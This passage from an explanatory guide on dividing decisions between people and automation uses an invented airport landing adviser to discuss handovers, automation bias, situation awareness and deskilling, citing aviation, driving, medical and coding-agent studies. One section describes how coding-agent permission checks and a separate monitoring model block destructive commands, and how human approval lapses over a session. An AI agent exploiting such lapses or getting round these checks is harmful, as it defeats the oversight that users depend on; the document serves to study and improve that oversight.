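For the landing adviser, the finished allocation might look like this, using NASA's levels (illustrative):

| Function | Level | Reason | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the traffic | Observe 4 | Software tracks every aircraft, but the controller must also see those it doesn't highlight | Traffic outgrows the display |
| Predict arrival times | Orient 4 | The adviser predicts better, but only the controller hears the pilots | The adviser gains reliable access to what pilots say |
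| Rank the sequences | Decide 3 | A poor order costs fuel, and trials favour the two together | The adviser alone does better than the two together |
| Instruct the pilots | Act 1 | The regulator requires a licensed controller | The rule changes |
| Update the arrivals list on colleagues' screens | Act 6 | The controller can correct a wrong entry in seconds | Colleagues start acting on the list without checking it |

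The last column is easy to leave out, but it is probably the most useful to whoever inherits the system, because reasons stop applying at different times and the allocation itself doesn't show which ones still hold. According to Proud and colleagues, NASA gave most decisions in the Apollo programme to controllers on the ground because computers were slow, had little memory and could not improve much before President Kennedy's deadline. NASA had no such deadline for the Space Shuttle but still kept most decisions on the ground, partly because changing the way it flew would have cost too much. An engineer who saw only the two allocations could easily conclude that NASA had judged people better at the job both times.

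The record should also include the numbers used to make each choice. If the team chose full review of the landing sequences because it put R at 10, its successors can check whether a missed error is still serious enough to justify that value. They can also check whether the reviewer still catches 60% of the errors, since that share may have fallen after a year in which the adviser was nearly always right.

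## Let decisions pass between human and machine during operation

Suppose the invented airport lets the adviser set the landing order alone in light traffic, while the controller still radios every instruction. When a storm makes the traffic harder to manage, she should take over that decision. The design team has to plan this handover, the transfer of authority over a decision while the system is running, as carefully as the original allocation.

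### Who changes the level of automation

Engineers call automation adaptive if it changes its own level and adaptable if the operator changes the level. An adaptive adviser would stop deciding the order when traffic passed a set limit. With an adaptable one, the controller would press a button when she wanted to decide the order herself again.

The button keeps the operator in charge, but she has to notice that she needs it, probably when she is busiest. An adaptive adviser spares her that effort but can surprise her. She may still believe it is fixing the order after it has stopped. A common compromise is for the software to propose the change and the operator to accept it.

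In Claude Code, a product in which an AI agent writes and runs software, either the user or the software can change who approves the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users can change the permission settings with a keystroke. In one setting, users approve actions individually. In another, auto mode, a separate model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. If the agent can't make progress after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

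### What starts a handover

Five kinds of trigger are available, each with its own weakness (examples illustrative):

| Trigger | Example for the landing adviser | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A pilot declares an emergency | Designers must think of the event in advance |
| Measured performance | Three of the last ten arrival times were wrong by over a minute | The errors have already happened |
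| Workload | More than eight aircraft are on the controller's frequency | A count doesn't show how difficult the traffic is |
| Model uncertainty | The likely arrival times for one aircraft span more than 60 seconds | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Leaving the design conditions | The wind is stronger than any in the training data | Some unfamiliar conditions don't show up in the measurements |

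The system needs one check on the model's uncertainty and another on whether it is operating in the conditions it was designed for. If the training data included no strong winds, the model's uncertainty estimate may be just as low in a gale, but a simple limit on wind speed would detect that the conditions are outside the design range.

In *Dynamic Decision Custody in Uncertainty* (INCOSE magazine, August 2026), Larri Rosser, a systems engineer at Raytheon, proposes combining several triggers for a handover. Rosser uses "authority" to mean ultimate accountability for a decision and "custody" to mean executing it at a given moment. A handover moves custody but can leave authority where it was.

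Rosser's example is a system that looks for malicious messages. Under fixed custody, software quarantines messages that match a known threat and sends the rest to an analyst. Under adaptive custody, the split changes with load, confidence and risk. If messages arrive faster than people can read them, the software classifies more itself and passes on only those it classifies with low confidence. If unfamiliar patterns increase, it sends more to people. Under dynamic custody, people and software also change the rules as they work. The software groups messages that fit no existing rule, and analysts identify the new threat and validate a new filter.

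Fixed custody can fail when conditions change. A rare kind of message can suddenly become common, and then a route designed for a few exceptions has to handle thousands. Adaptive custody can respond to such changes, but its triggers can conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 messages arrive each hour, 5% are unfamiliar and need an analyst, and analysts can read 100. They can easily handle those 50. During a new kind of attack, 3,000 messages arrive each hour and 20% are unfamiliar, so 600 need an analyst. The workload trigger would then reduce the number of messages sent to analysts, while the risk trigger would increase it.

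Rosser doesn't rank the triggers, so a design team would have to. The team could also avoid the choice by quarantining the 500 messages that nobody has time to read, though this would delay some legitimate mail. Similarly, the airport could keep some aircraft waiting further out, which would lower the controller's workload without relying on the adviser in unfamiliar conditions.

Rosser's proposal is conceptual and includes no thresholds, handover procedure or test results. Dynamic custody would be the hardest form to test, since the rules a team checks before launch may have changed a month later. Separating custody from accountability could also be unfair to the controller, who might have to answer for a landing order that the adviser set while she was dealing with something else.

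### A handover step by step

For the landing adviser, a handover to the controller could go like this (illustrative):

1. **Trigger:** the adviser's uncertainty about an arrival time passes the limit.
2. **Offer:** the display shows which decision is coming to the controller, why, how long she has and what will happen if she doesn't respond.
3. **Acceptance:** she presses a key that has no other use.
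4. **Confirmation:** the system records that she now holds the decision and displays this, and the adviser stops changing the order.
5. **Fallback:** if she hasn't accepted by the deadline, the aircraft already in the sequence keep their places and the newcomer waits in a holding pattern.

The offer should be short. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a paper on supervising coding agents, argues that oversight depends more on making the relevant information accessible at the right time than on exposing more information. The controller needs to know which two aircraft the adviser can't put in order and which instructions are still taking effect, but not the details of every flight on her screen.

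Exactly one party should hold the decision at a time. If both do, the controller may put the new aircraft third while the adviser puts it second, and a colleague will work from whichever order reached the screen last. If neither does, nobody places the aircraft in the order. This can happen when the adviser stops deciding as soon as it offers the decision to the controller, who is talking to a pilot and hasn't read the offer. The party giving up a decision should therefore keep it until the other accepts.

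Messages alone can't guarantee that the controller and the adviser agree on which of them holds a decision, because any message can get lost. If the controller's acceptance never arrives, she believes she holds the decision while the adviser carries on deciding. Engineers can solve this by keeping a single record of the current holder. Both parties check the record before acting, and the decision moves only when the record changes. If the controller's display loses contact with the record, it should show that the holder is unknown rather than the last name it received.

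### A margin between thresholds

If one threshold governs both directions, small fluctuations can send a decision back and forth, which engineers call flapping. Suppose the controller takes over when the range of likely arrival times exceeds 60 seconds. The table compares returning the decision as soon as the range drops back below 60 with returning it only below 40 (illustrative readings, one minute apart):

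| Range (seconds) | 55 | 61 | 58 | 62 | 57 | 63 | 48 | 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return below 60 | Adviser | Controller | Adviser | Controller | Adviser | Controller | Adviser | Adviser |
| Return below 40 | Adviser | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller | Adviser |

The single threshold causes six handovers in five minutes, and the margin reduces them to two. The margin works like the hysteresis that keeps a landing sequence steady. It has to be wider than the ordinary fluctuation in the readings, but if it is very wide, the controller keeps the decision long after the adviser could have taken it back.

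### The time budget

A handover also has to fit into the time budget, the time between the first sign that a decision is needed and the last moment at which it still helps. Suppose the newcomer must turn in 60 seconds (all times illustrative):

| Step | Planned | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects that a decision is needed | 5 s | 5 s |
| The controller notices the offer | 5 s | 5 s |
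| She understands the situation | 25 s | 50 s |
| She decides | 10 s | 10 s |
| She transmits the instruction | 10 s | 10 s |
| **Total** | **55 s** | **80 s** |

The plan leaves five seconds to spare, but in the slow case the decision comes 20 seconds late. Understanding is the step most likely to overrun, because someone who has been watching a machine make the decisions must first work out what is going on.

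A time budget based on averages can hide late decisions. If understanding takes 20 seconds in seven cases out of ten, 30 seconds in two and 50 seconds in one, the average is the planned 25 seconds, but one decision in ten is still 20 seconds late. The team should plan for the slow cases it sees in simulation and decide how many of them it can leave to the fallback.

One remedy is to trigger the system earlier. Starting 20 seconds sooner would let the slow decision arrive just in time, and starting 25 seconds sooner would restore the five spare seconds. But earlier predictions are less certain, so more offers are unnecessary. If eight in ten offers are needed at the later trigger and only five in ten at the earlier one, the controller has to read 16 offers instead of 10 to deal with the same eight problems.

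Better context doesn't add false alarms. If the display highlighted the conflict and cut reading time in the slow case from 50 seconds to 30, the total would be exactly 60 seconds. The danger is that a summary leaves out something important and the controller decides quickly but wrongly.

A fallback doesn't make the controller faster, but it limits the harm when she is late. It also has to start in time, so if it needs a ten-second radio call, somebody must begin the call by the 50th second. The adviser at this airport has no radio, so a fallback that needs no call is better. When the newcomer first makes contact, the controller can tell the pilot to hold at a certain point until she calls again. If she is late, the aircraft keeps holding. This is safer than the countdown in van Tuijn and colleagues' naval design, where a critical action goes ahead if nobody objects.

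Holding is dangerous for an aircraft short of fuel, so it needs another fallback, such as a second controller who is free to take over. For ordinary arrivals, the team should probably improve the context first and use the holding pattern only for cases that still run late. If simulations show that too many aircraft have to hold, the team can move the trigger earlier.

### Fighter aircraft and cars

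Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft takes control without waiting for the pilot's permission, because the pilot may have lost consciousness in a hard turn. On the F-16, software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. Just before it would be too late to avoid the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot. If the pilot has already pulled up, the predicted path clears the ground and the software does nothing. The late trigger also keeps the software from interfering with deliberate low flying, since such interference would tempt pilots to switch it off.

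*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h on roads with a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. When such a system needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The cause may be planned, such as a motorway exit, or unplanned, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. Any film or game on the car's displays stops when the demand begins, which helps the driver notice it. If the driver doesn't take over, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to limit the danger to its occupants and other road users, and it must be able to come to a stop. The driver can override the system at any time.

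Under the regulation, the system handles the most urgent cases itself, performing an emergency manoeuvre if avoiding a collision would take braking of at least 5 m/s². A car at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres a second, so it reaches a load lying 150 metres ahead in about four seconds. A driver who has been watching a film could hardly look up and understand the scene in that time, but the car can stop within about 130 metres once it is braking at 5 m/s².

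The regulation also covers a data recorder that shows how the system and the driver interacted. Investigators can use this record to establish whether the driver or the system was in control, which is hard to reconstruct from memory after a crash.

### Waymo's requests for help

Waymo's robotaxis can request help from people without handing over the driving. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes "fleet response" agents who answer questions from a car's software. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and request remote assistance when unsure.

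On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point and that videos showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally send a person a request to confirm what they plan to do. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge in requests created a backlog, so some answers came late and added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves.

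Waymo doesn't give the number of requests, staff or stranded cars, but a calculation shows how such a backlog can arise. Suppose a fleet has 200 vehicles and each request takes 30 seconds of a person's time (illustrative). The average number of busy staff is

200 × requests per vehicle per hour × 30 / 3,600.

An average of 1.7 people are busy at one request an hour, and 20 at twelve an hour.

Now suppose four people are on duty, more than twice the usual need. Together they can answer 480 requests an hour, so each of the 200 cars gets an answer only once every 25 minutes. A car that would make twelve requests an hour with no waiting drives for four and a half minutes between requests and needs 30 seconds of help, so it spends the other 20 minutes waiting. At any moment about 160 cars are waiting, four are getting help and 36 are driving.

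Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car, but 160 stopped cars can block streets across a city. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean freeing certain cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. When many cars send requests about the same power cut, answering once for the whole fleet would also save more time than adding a few staff.

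Waymo's remedy is to give its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It says the confirmation checks date from its cautious early deployment. Fewer checks will reduce the backlog but also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake. Waymo doesn't report how often a check changed what a car did, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the checks provided.

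Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. But that software determined when the cars asked for help, so staffing levels and the rule for asking need to match. Cummings told Insurance Journal that the outage highlights the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. A regulator could, for example, require a test in which most of the fleet asks for help within ten minutes.

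### Should people decide earlier?

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an opinion article for Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano argue that a commander who approves or vetoes a strike at the last moment comes in too late, even with enough time to decide. By then software may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving few real options. Approving every intermediate step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive, so they would build the commander's intent into the software in advance, as limits and priorities that guide every automated choice.

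Letting the landing adviser make some decisions itself could save the controller time. Suppose the adviser proposes 60 changes to the landing order an hour, and she needs 40 seconds to notice, understand and decide on each one. She would spend 40 minutes of every hour on approvals. If she and her managers agreed in advance that the adviser could swap two aircraft of the same type more than 20 miles out, and this covered 50 of the 60 changes, she would spend less than seven minutes an hour on the rest.

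But people who write rules months in advance can't know that a pilot will report a sick passenger on a particular flight. An INSS essay on autonomous AI in armed conflict calls for human command to stay "actionable at every level", with the ability to intervene, redirect or terminate an action. Upstream rules alone can't provide that ability, so with the landing adviser, the controller can also stop a change the rules allow.

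Couch and Miller (2025) argue in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations* that AI can't speed up a decision while a person is in the loop on it. They propose keeping people on the loop for lower-level decisions and in the loop for higher-level ones. In their example, a pilot has to identify another aircraft as friendly, neutral or hostile. Software handles the sensors and recommends an identification under the pilot's supervision, and the pilot makes the final decision.

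Annett and Giordano distrust decisions made this late, but the proposed display partly addresses their objection by showing where the sensors disagree. The pilot can then decide which sensors to rely on or look for more information. A person who can see how the options arose has more influence over a late decision than one who sees only a recommendation.

Annett and Giordano's own scheme isn't yet clear enough to build. It treats an agent's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies, A(f), with lasting goals at the slow end and quick reactions at the fast end. A weighting function, W(f), keeps the slow part and strengthens or weakens the fast part to produce the governed behaviour, S(f). The article doesn't explain how to measure the frequency of a commander's intent. It also defines S(f) inconsistently, as the system's realised behaviour in the text but as supervisory constraints in the diagram's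 caption.

A week before the article came out, Annett and Giordano took a more moderate position in the second part of *Losing the Loop*. They called for mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, along with decision logs that auditors can inspect. They also wanted more human involvement where the risk is high and allowed more autonomy where time is short. The essay doesn't resolve the conflict that arises when a decision is both risky and urgent, such as one about an incoming missile. Upstream rules are most useful in those cases because nobody has time for a checkpoint, but they are also the hardest to write well.

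### How people approve and interrupt AI agents

Many coding agents ask for permission before they act, so they provide some data on this dispute. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This suggests that people examine plans more closely, which favours having them decide earlier. But the difference could also arise because plans are wrong more often than routine commands.

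An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives a better idea of how closely people check permission requests. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 professional testers, who had been hired for a coding study, rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's checking model blocked 89% of the same commands.

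The testers rejected only six commands that the model would have let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than working programmers. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the model blocks safe ones. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that asking a controller for approval all day is risky.

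Frequent requests for approval also encourage people to avoid them. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's work steps compared with 5% for new users.

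Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would give them more reasons to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). The agent also stops by itself, and it asks questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval in only 11%.

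Interrupting works only if people notice when it is needed. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) interviewed 12 people about their everyday use of AI and found that their oversight often lapsed without their noticing. A participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) admitted approving requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Another said that following an agent too closely defeats the purpose of using one. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to do so only when something risky or unexpected happened.

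These small studies can't show which arrangement is safest, but they are consistent with combining early decisions with selective approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already start overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning its task, and later check its results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests allowing low-risk actions, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also recommends checkpoints for undoing an agent's actions and records of those actions. Only 20% of the developers it studied kept or audited such records.

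## Give people what they need to hold their part

A controller who approves only the risky changes to the landing order makes fewer decisions, but the ones she keeps are harder. Between those decisions, the adviser does the work for long stretches, and she can lose track of the traffic and, over months, some of her skill. Supervisors in this position can be slow or wrong when the automation fails, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reports that the more functions automation covers and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they have to.

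### Situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A controller might see that two aircraft are eight miles apart, understand that the one behind is 80 knots faster, and expect the gap to shrink to four miles within three minutes. She can skip most of this work if she reads a finished sequence. People also remember what they have worked out better than what they have read, which psychologists call the generation effect.

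In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested people on a navigation task in which an expert system, an older kind of AI that gives advice, helped them make decisions. Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) lists the five conditions: people decided alone, received a suggestion, approved the system's decision before it acted, could only veto it, or had no part in it. The share of correct responses was highest under manual control and lowest under full automation. After the expert system failed, people with poor awareness also took longer to decide. Endsley and Kiris attributed most of the loss to people processing information passively instead of actively.

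A team can test this for the landing adviser by stopping a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanking the screen and asking the controller which aircraft lands third, which gap is tightest and what will need her attention in the next two minutes. The team could require her to score at least 90% of what she scores when she sequences by hand (the figure is illustrative). Some researchers object that blanking the screen tests memory, while a skilled operator often needs to know only where to look. The objection matters here because the radar will still be working if the adviser fails. The team could therefore leave the radar on for some questions and time the answers.

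### More automation, worse recovery

Endsley and Kiris studied one task, but a meta-analysis that Onnasch led in 2014 covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more within a stage of the work or takes over a later stage. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarises the meta-analysis, which found that more automation helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

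Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis used ranks. A value of +1 means a measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means it fell with every step.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
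| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

The harm seemed to grow most when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The landing adviser crosses it when it goes from predicting arrival times to proposing a landing order. If the team is worried about breakdowns, then in moderate traffic it could have the adviser show only the times and let the controller choose the order.

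The −0.90 figure is less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a complete breakdown, and both came from members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. The average for all nine experiments with breakdowns, −0.34, is a safer guide, but their results varied widely. Five showed harm, three showed practically none, and one leaned towards a benefit.

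The main challenge to the lumberjack model comes from nuclear power. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews as they carried out procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and neither workload nor performance after a failure changed as the model predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued in an earlier exchange that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not carry over.

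Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the effect properly. A valve failed in the plant, but the software that guided the crews through the procedure kept working, so it would not be expected to do harm. The awareness questionnaire tested whether operators knew which measurements were important, and a well-trained operator may know that without knowing their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, too few to detect a moderate difference reliably, and the experiment did not measure routine performance. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer each point and keep their sceptical conclusion.

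The objection about the valve matters most for the landing adviser, because a trained model can itself give bad advice. Jamieson and Skraaning are still right that professionals might cope better than students. Failures in the laboratory usually happen at random, whereas a controller may learn that the adviser does badly in gusty wind and watch it more closely then. The team should treat the trade-off as a likely risk and measure it with its own controllers.

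### Monitoring a machine that is nearly always right

An aware controller can still miss an error if she has stopped looking for one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability was constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

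After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% in the group whose routine kept changing. But when monitoring was their only task, people did it very well, whatever the reliability, so boredom alone doesn't explain the misses. People seem to move their attention to work that visibly needs it, and they have no reason to move it back when the machine is steady.

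This is hard to resist because errors are rare and checking takes time. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and a proper check takes 20 seconds. The controller must then do more than five and a half hours of checking for every error she could catch, all while pilots are calling her. If engineers make the adviser ten times as reliable, that rises to about 56 hours.

Telling the controller to stay alert won't change these numbers. It would be better to require that every foreseeable failure of the adviser trigger a signal that reaches her without her looking for it. A simple program could apply fixed spacing rules to each proposal and sound a warning within five seconds if a gap is too small. It should not rely on the adviser's predictions, because one wrong prediction could then cause errors in both. The team should test the controller's response with a single failure in a long session.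 People often miss the first failure and become better at catching later ones, so a session with ten failures would overstate her performance.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output, or its silence, over other available evidence. The controller makes an error of commission if she accepts the adviser's recommendation to put an aircraft fifth in line even though the pilot has told her he is short of fuel. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks a closing gap because no warning sounded. The warning program can therefore lead to new errors if she starts to treat its silence as proof that all is well.

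Doctors working with a language model show the first kind of error. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. Half the physicians received correct advice throughout, while the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second, although all the physicians had been trained to use AI. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the cases with faulty advice the physicians would have diagnosed correctly on their own.

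It is similarly unclear why the software testers in Anthropic's 2026 experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. Some may have judged a command safe, and others may not have read it. A clearer display helps only the first group, so the second needs a different remedy.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. It concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent it. A second controller reviewing the same proposal is therefore a weaker safeguard than it may seem. The conclusion about training may be too sweeping, because some evidence shows that people behave differently after experiencing automation failures during practice, which probably has more effect than a lecture on AI errors.

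The requirement for the adviser should be based on how many of its wrong proposals the controller catches. In simulation, the team could mix several hundred good proposals with 20 wrong ones, including some that she could recognize as wrong only from a radio message, and spread them over many sessions. If she caught all 20, the team could be 95% confident that she catches more than 86% of errors of that kind. The requirement should also count the good proposals she rejects, since she could catch every error by rejecting everything.

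### Too little work, then too much

Designers often introduce automation to reduce workload, but in the 2014 meta-analysis, only six of 12 experiments found that people's workload ratings clearly fell with more automation. Four found no change, and two, including *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), found a clear rise. Evidence from partly automated cars is also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found a poor level of workload and others found about the same level as in manual driving.

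The real difficulty is that easy periods become easier and hard ones harder, which an average can hide. Gawron describes a simulator study in which Casner and Schooler asked 18 airline pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 21% of the time when it went as planned, and 7% when it did not. The pilots evidently brought their attention back when something unplanned happened. Mind wandering does the most harm when a problem has no obvious sign.

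Overload can build up for a reason that lies outside the control room. Suppose each arrival takes the controller one minute of work with the adviser and two and a half minutes without it (illustrative):

| Arrivals per hour | Work with the adviser | Work without it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 min | 20 min |
| 20 | 20 min | 50 min |
| 30 | 30 min | 75 min |

At 20 arrivals an hour, she can manage if the adviser fails. But the airport's managers may see that she is busy for only a third of the hour and accept 30 arrivals, which uses up the spare time she needs for emergencies. If the adviser then fails, 25 minutes of work arrives in the first 20 minutes, and she falls further behind from then on.

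The team can use the same figures to limit hourly arrivals. If unaided work should take no more than 48 minutes of an hour, the limit is 19 arrivals. The airport could exceed it only if it can hold aircraft further out, or add a trained colleague, before the queue becomes dangerous. With eight arrivals an hour, she has 52 idle minutes and could spend some of them sequencing by hand. The National Academies cite evidence that time spent in manual or automated control mainly affects workload, while the level of automation mainly affects awareness. The team therefore has to decide both how much the adviser does and for how long.

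### Losing the skill

The clearest warning about loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. Doctors then used the AI in some examinations and not in others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

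Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 10.5. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A likely mechanism is that they got used to the AI directing their eyes and searched less actively when it was off. But the study is observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the pace of work. It also can't distinguish a lost ability from a temporary habit, which a few weeks without AI might reverse.

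Pilots seem to keep some skills much better than others. Gawron reports that Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual flying held up, but their thinking skills did not. They navigated worse with conventional radio beacons than with the flight computer, and they were worse at recognising failures when the automation was absent. The landing controller's work relies mostly on thinking skills, since she has to keep a changing order in her head and predict how it will develop.

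A newcomer may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it 67%. The group with AI was not significantly faster. An airport that introduces the adviser will in time have controllers who trained with it from their first day. They need to learn to sequence by hand first, because they don't yet have a skill to keep in practice.

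Ordinary records are too noisy to reveal the loss in one person. If a doctor did 50 examinations before and 50 after, with the detection rates from the Polish study, the margin of error on the difference would be about 17 percentage points, nearly three times the fall. The airport should therefore test each controller on a fixed set of simulated traffic problems before introducing the adviser, and on equivalent problems every few months afterward. She must still meet her original standard without help.

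### Explanations, context and confidence displays

Most teams try explanations first. Reviews report that automation transparency, which means showing a system's goals, reasons and expected results, can improve awareness and recovery from failures. The results for AI advice are less favourable, and Berger and colleagues found a loss where people got explanations but no feedback. The National Academies point to a more basic limit. Transparency helps only once a person is paying attention to the system, so an explanation beside the landing sequence can't help a controller who is looking at something else.

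Another option is to show people the situation before they see any advice. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) tested this with an imaginary Mars landing. Online volunteers decided whether to send a probe down or abort. Some first saw the satellite positions, dust storms and entry angle, while others went directly to six charts about the proposed flight path. Each person then made a decision, saw the AI's and made a final choice. In the first phase, the AI was always right. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a particular condition that nobody had told the volunteers about.

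Each phase had 90 participants, divided among six groups. Those who saw the context first made better initial and final judgements and were better at working out when the AI failed. But they also saw the computer's verdict on the conditions, which was always correct, so part of the gain may have come from that help. They also had no time limit, whereas a controller has only seconds, and the order of information on her screen matters only if she has time to take in both parts.

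Confidence displays have an even narrower effect. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that a confidence score led people to rely on a model more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not, but the joint decisions of person and model were no more accurate. A low score gives people a reason to doubt the answer but doesn't give them a better one. The landing controller is in a stronger position because she hears the pilots and may know something that settles the matter. The message "unsure whether BA12 or KL40 should go first" is more useful to her than "71% confident".

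### Judging before seeing the advice

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have people make their own decision before they see the machine's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think first, which were delaying the advice and showing it only on request. In their study of 199 participants, people using these designs followed wrong advice less often than people who simply received advice with explanations. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others, so they may be less effective for the people who most need them.

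The results were more troubling in a study of professionals. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful and were less willing to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. Answering first can make people attached to their own answer instead of the AI's, which could increase total errors if the AI is usually right.

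It is also uncertain how much time answering first adds. The radiologists took no longer when they answered first, presumably because they had to examine the X-ray anyway, but a controller would lose the planning time that the adviser saves her. Srivastava and colleagues' experiment can't settle the question because every group made a decision before seeing the AI's, which left no group for comparison.

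For the landing adviser, requiring a first judgement from the controller makes most sense when traffic is unusual and there is time to think. She could mark only the aircraft she would put first, rather than give a full sequence. This takes a few seconds and makes her consider fuel, distance and anything a pilot has said.

### Practice and rotation

The evidence for periods of manual work is broader than the evidence for any display. The National Academies cite experiments in which such periods reduced workload, improved performance and helped people keep their skills. Letting the operator choose when to switch also seems to work better than letting the software choose, according to a 2021 review they discuss, though few studies have compared the two. However, manual work is slower and, if the adviser is good, somewhat worse. For air traffic controllers, the best time for it is probably when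 traffic is moderate, because light traffic exercises little skill and practising in heavy traffic delays real aircraft.

None of these experiments shows how much practice is enough. The colonoscopy study suggests that a decline could appear within three months, so an annual refresher would be too rare to rely on. Practice must also cover the right skill. A controller who takes over a sequence the adviser has already built practises recovery, so she needs separate practice in building one from scratch.

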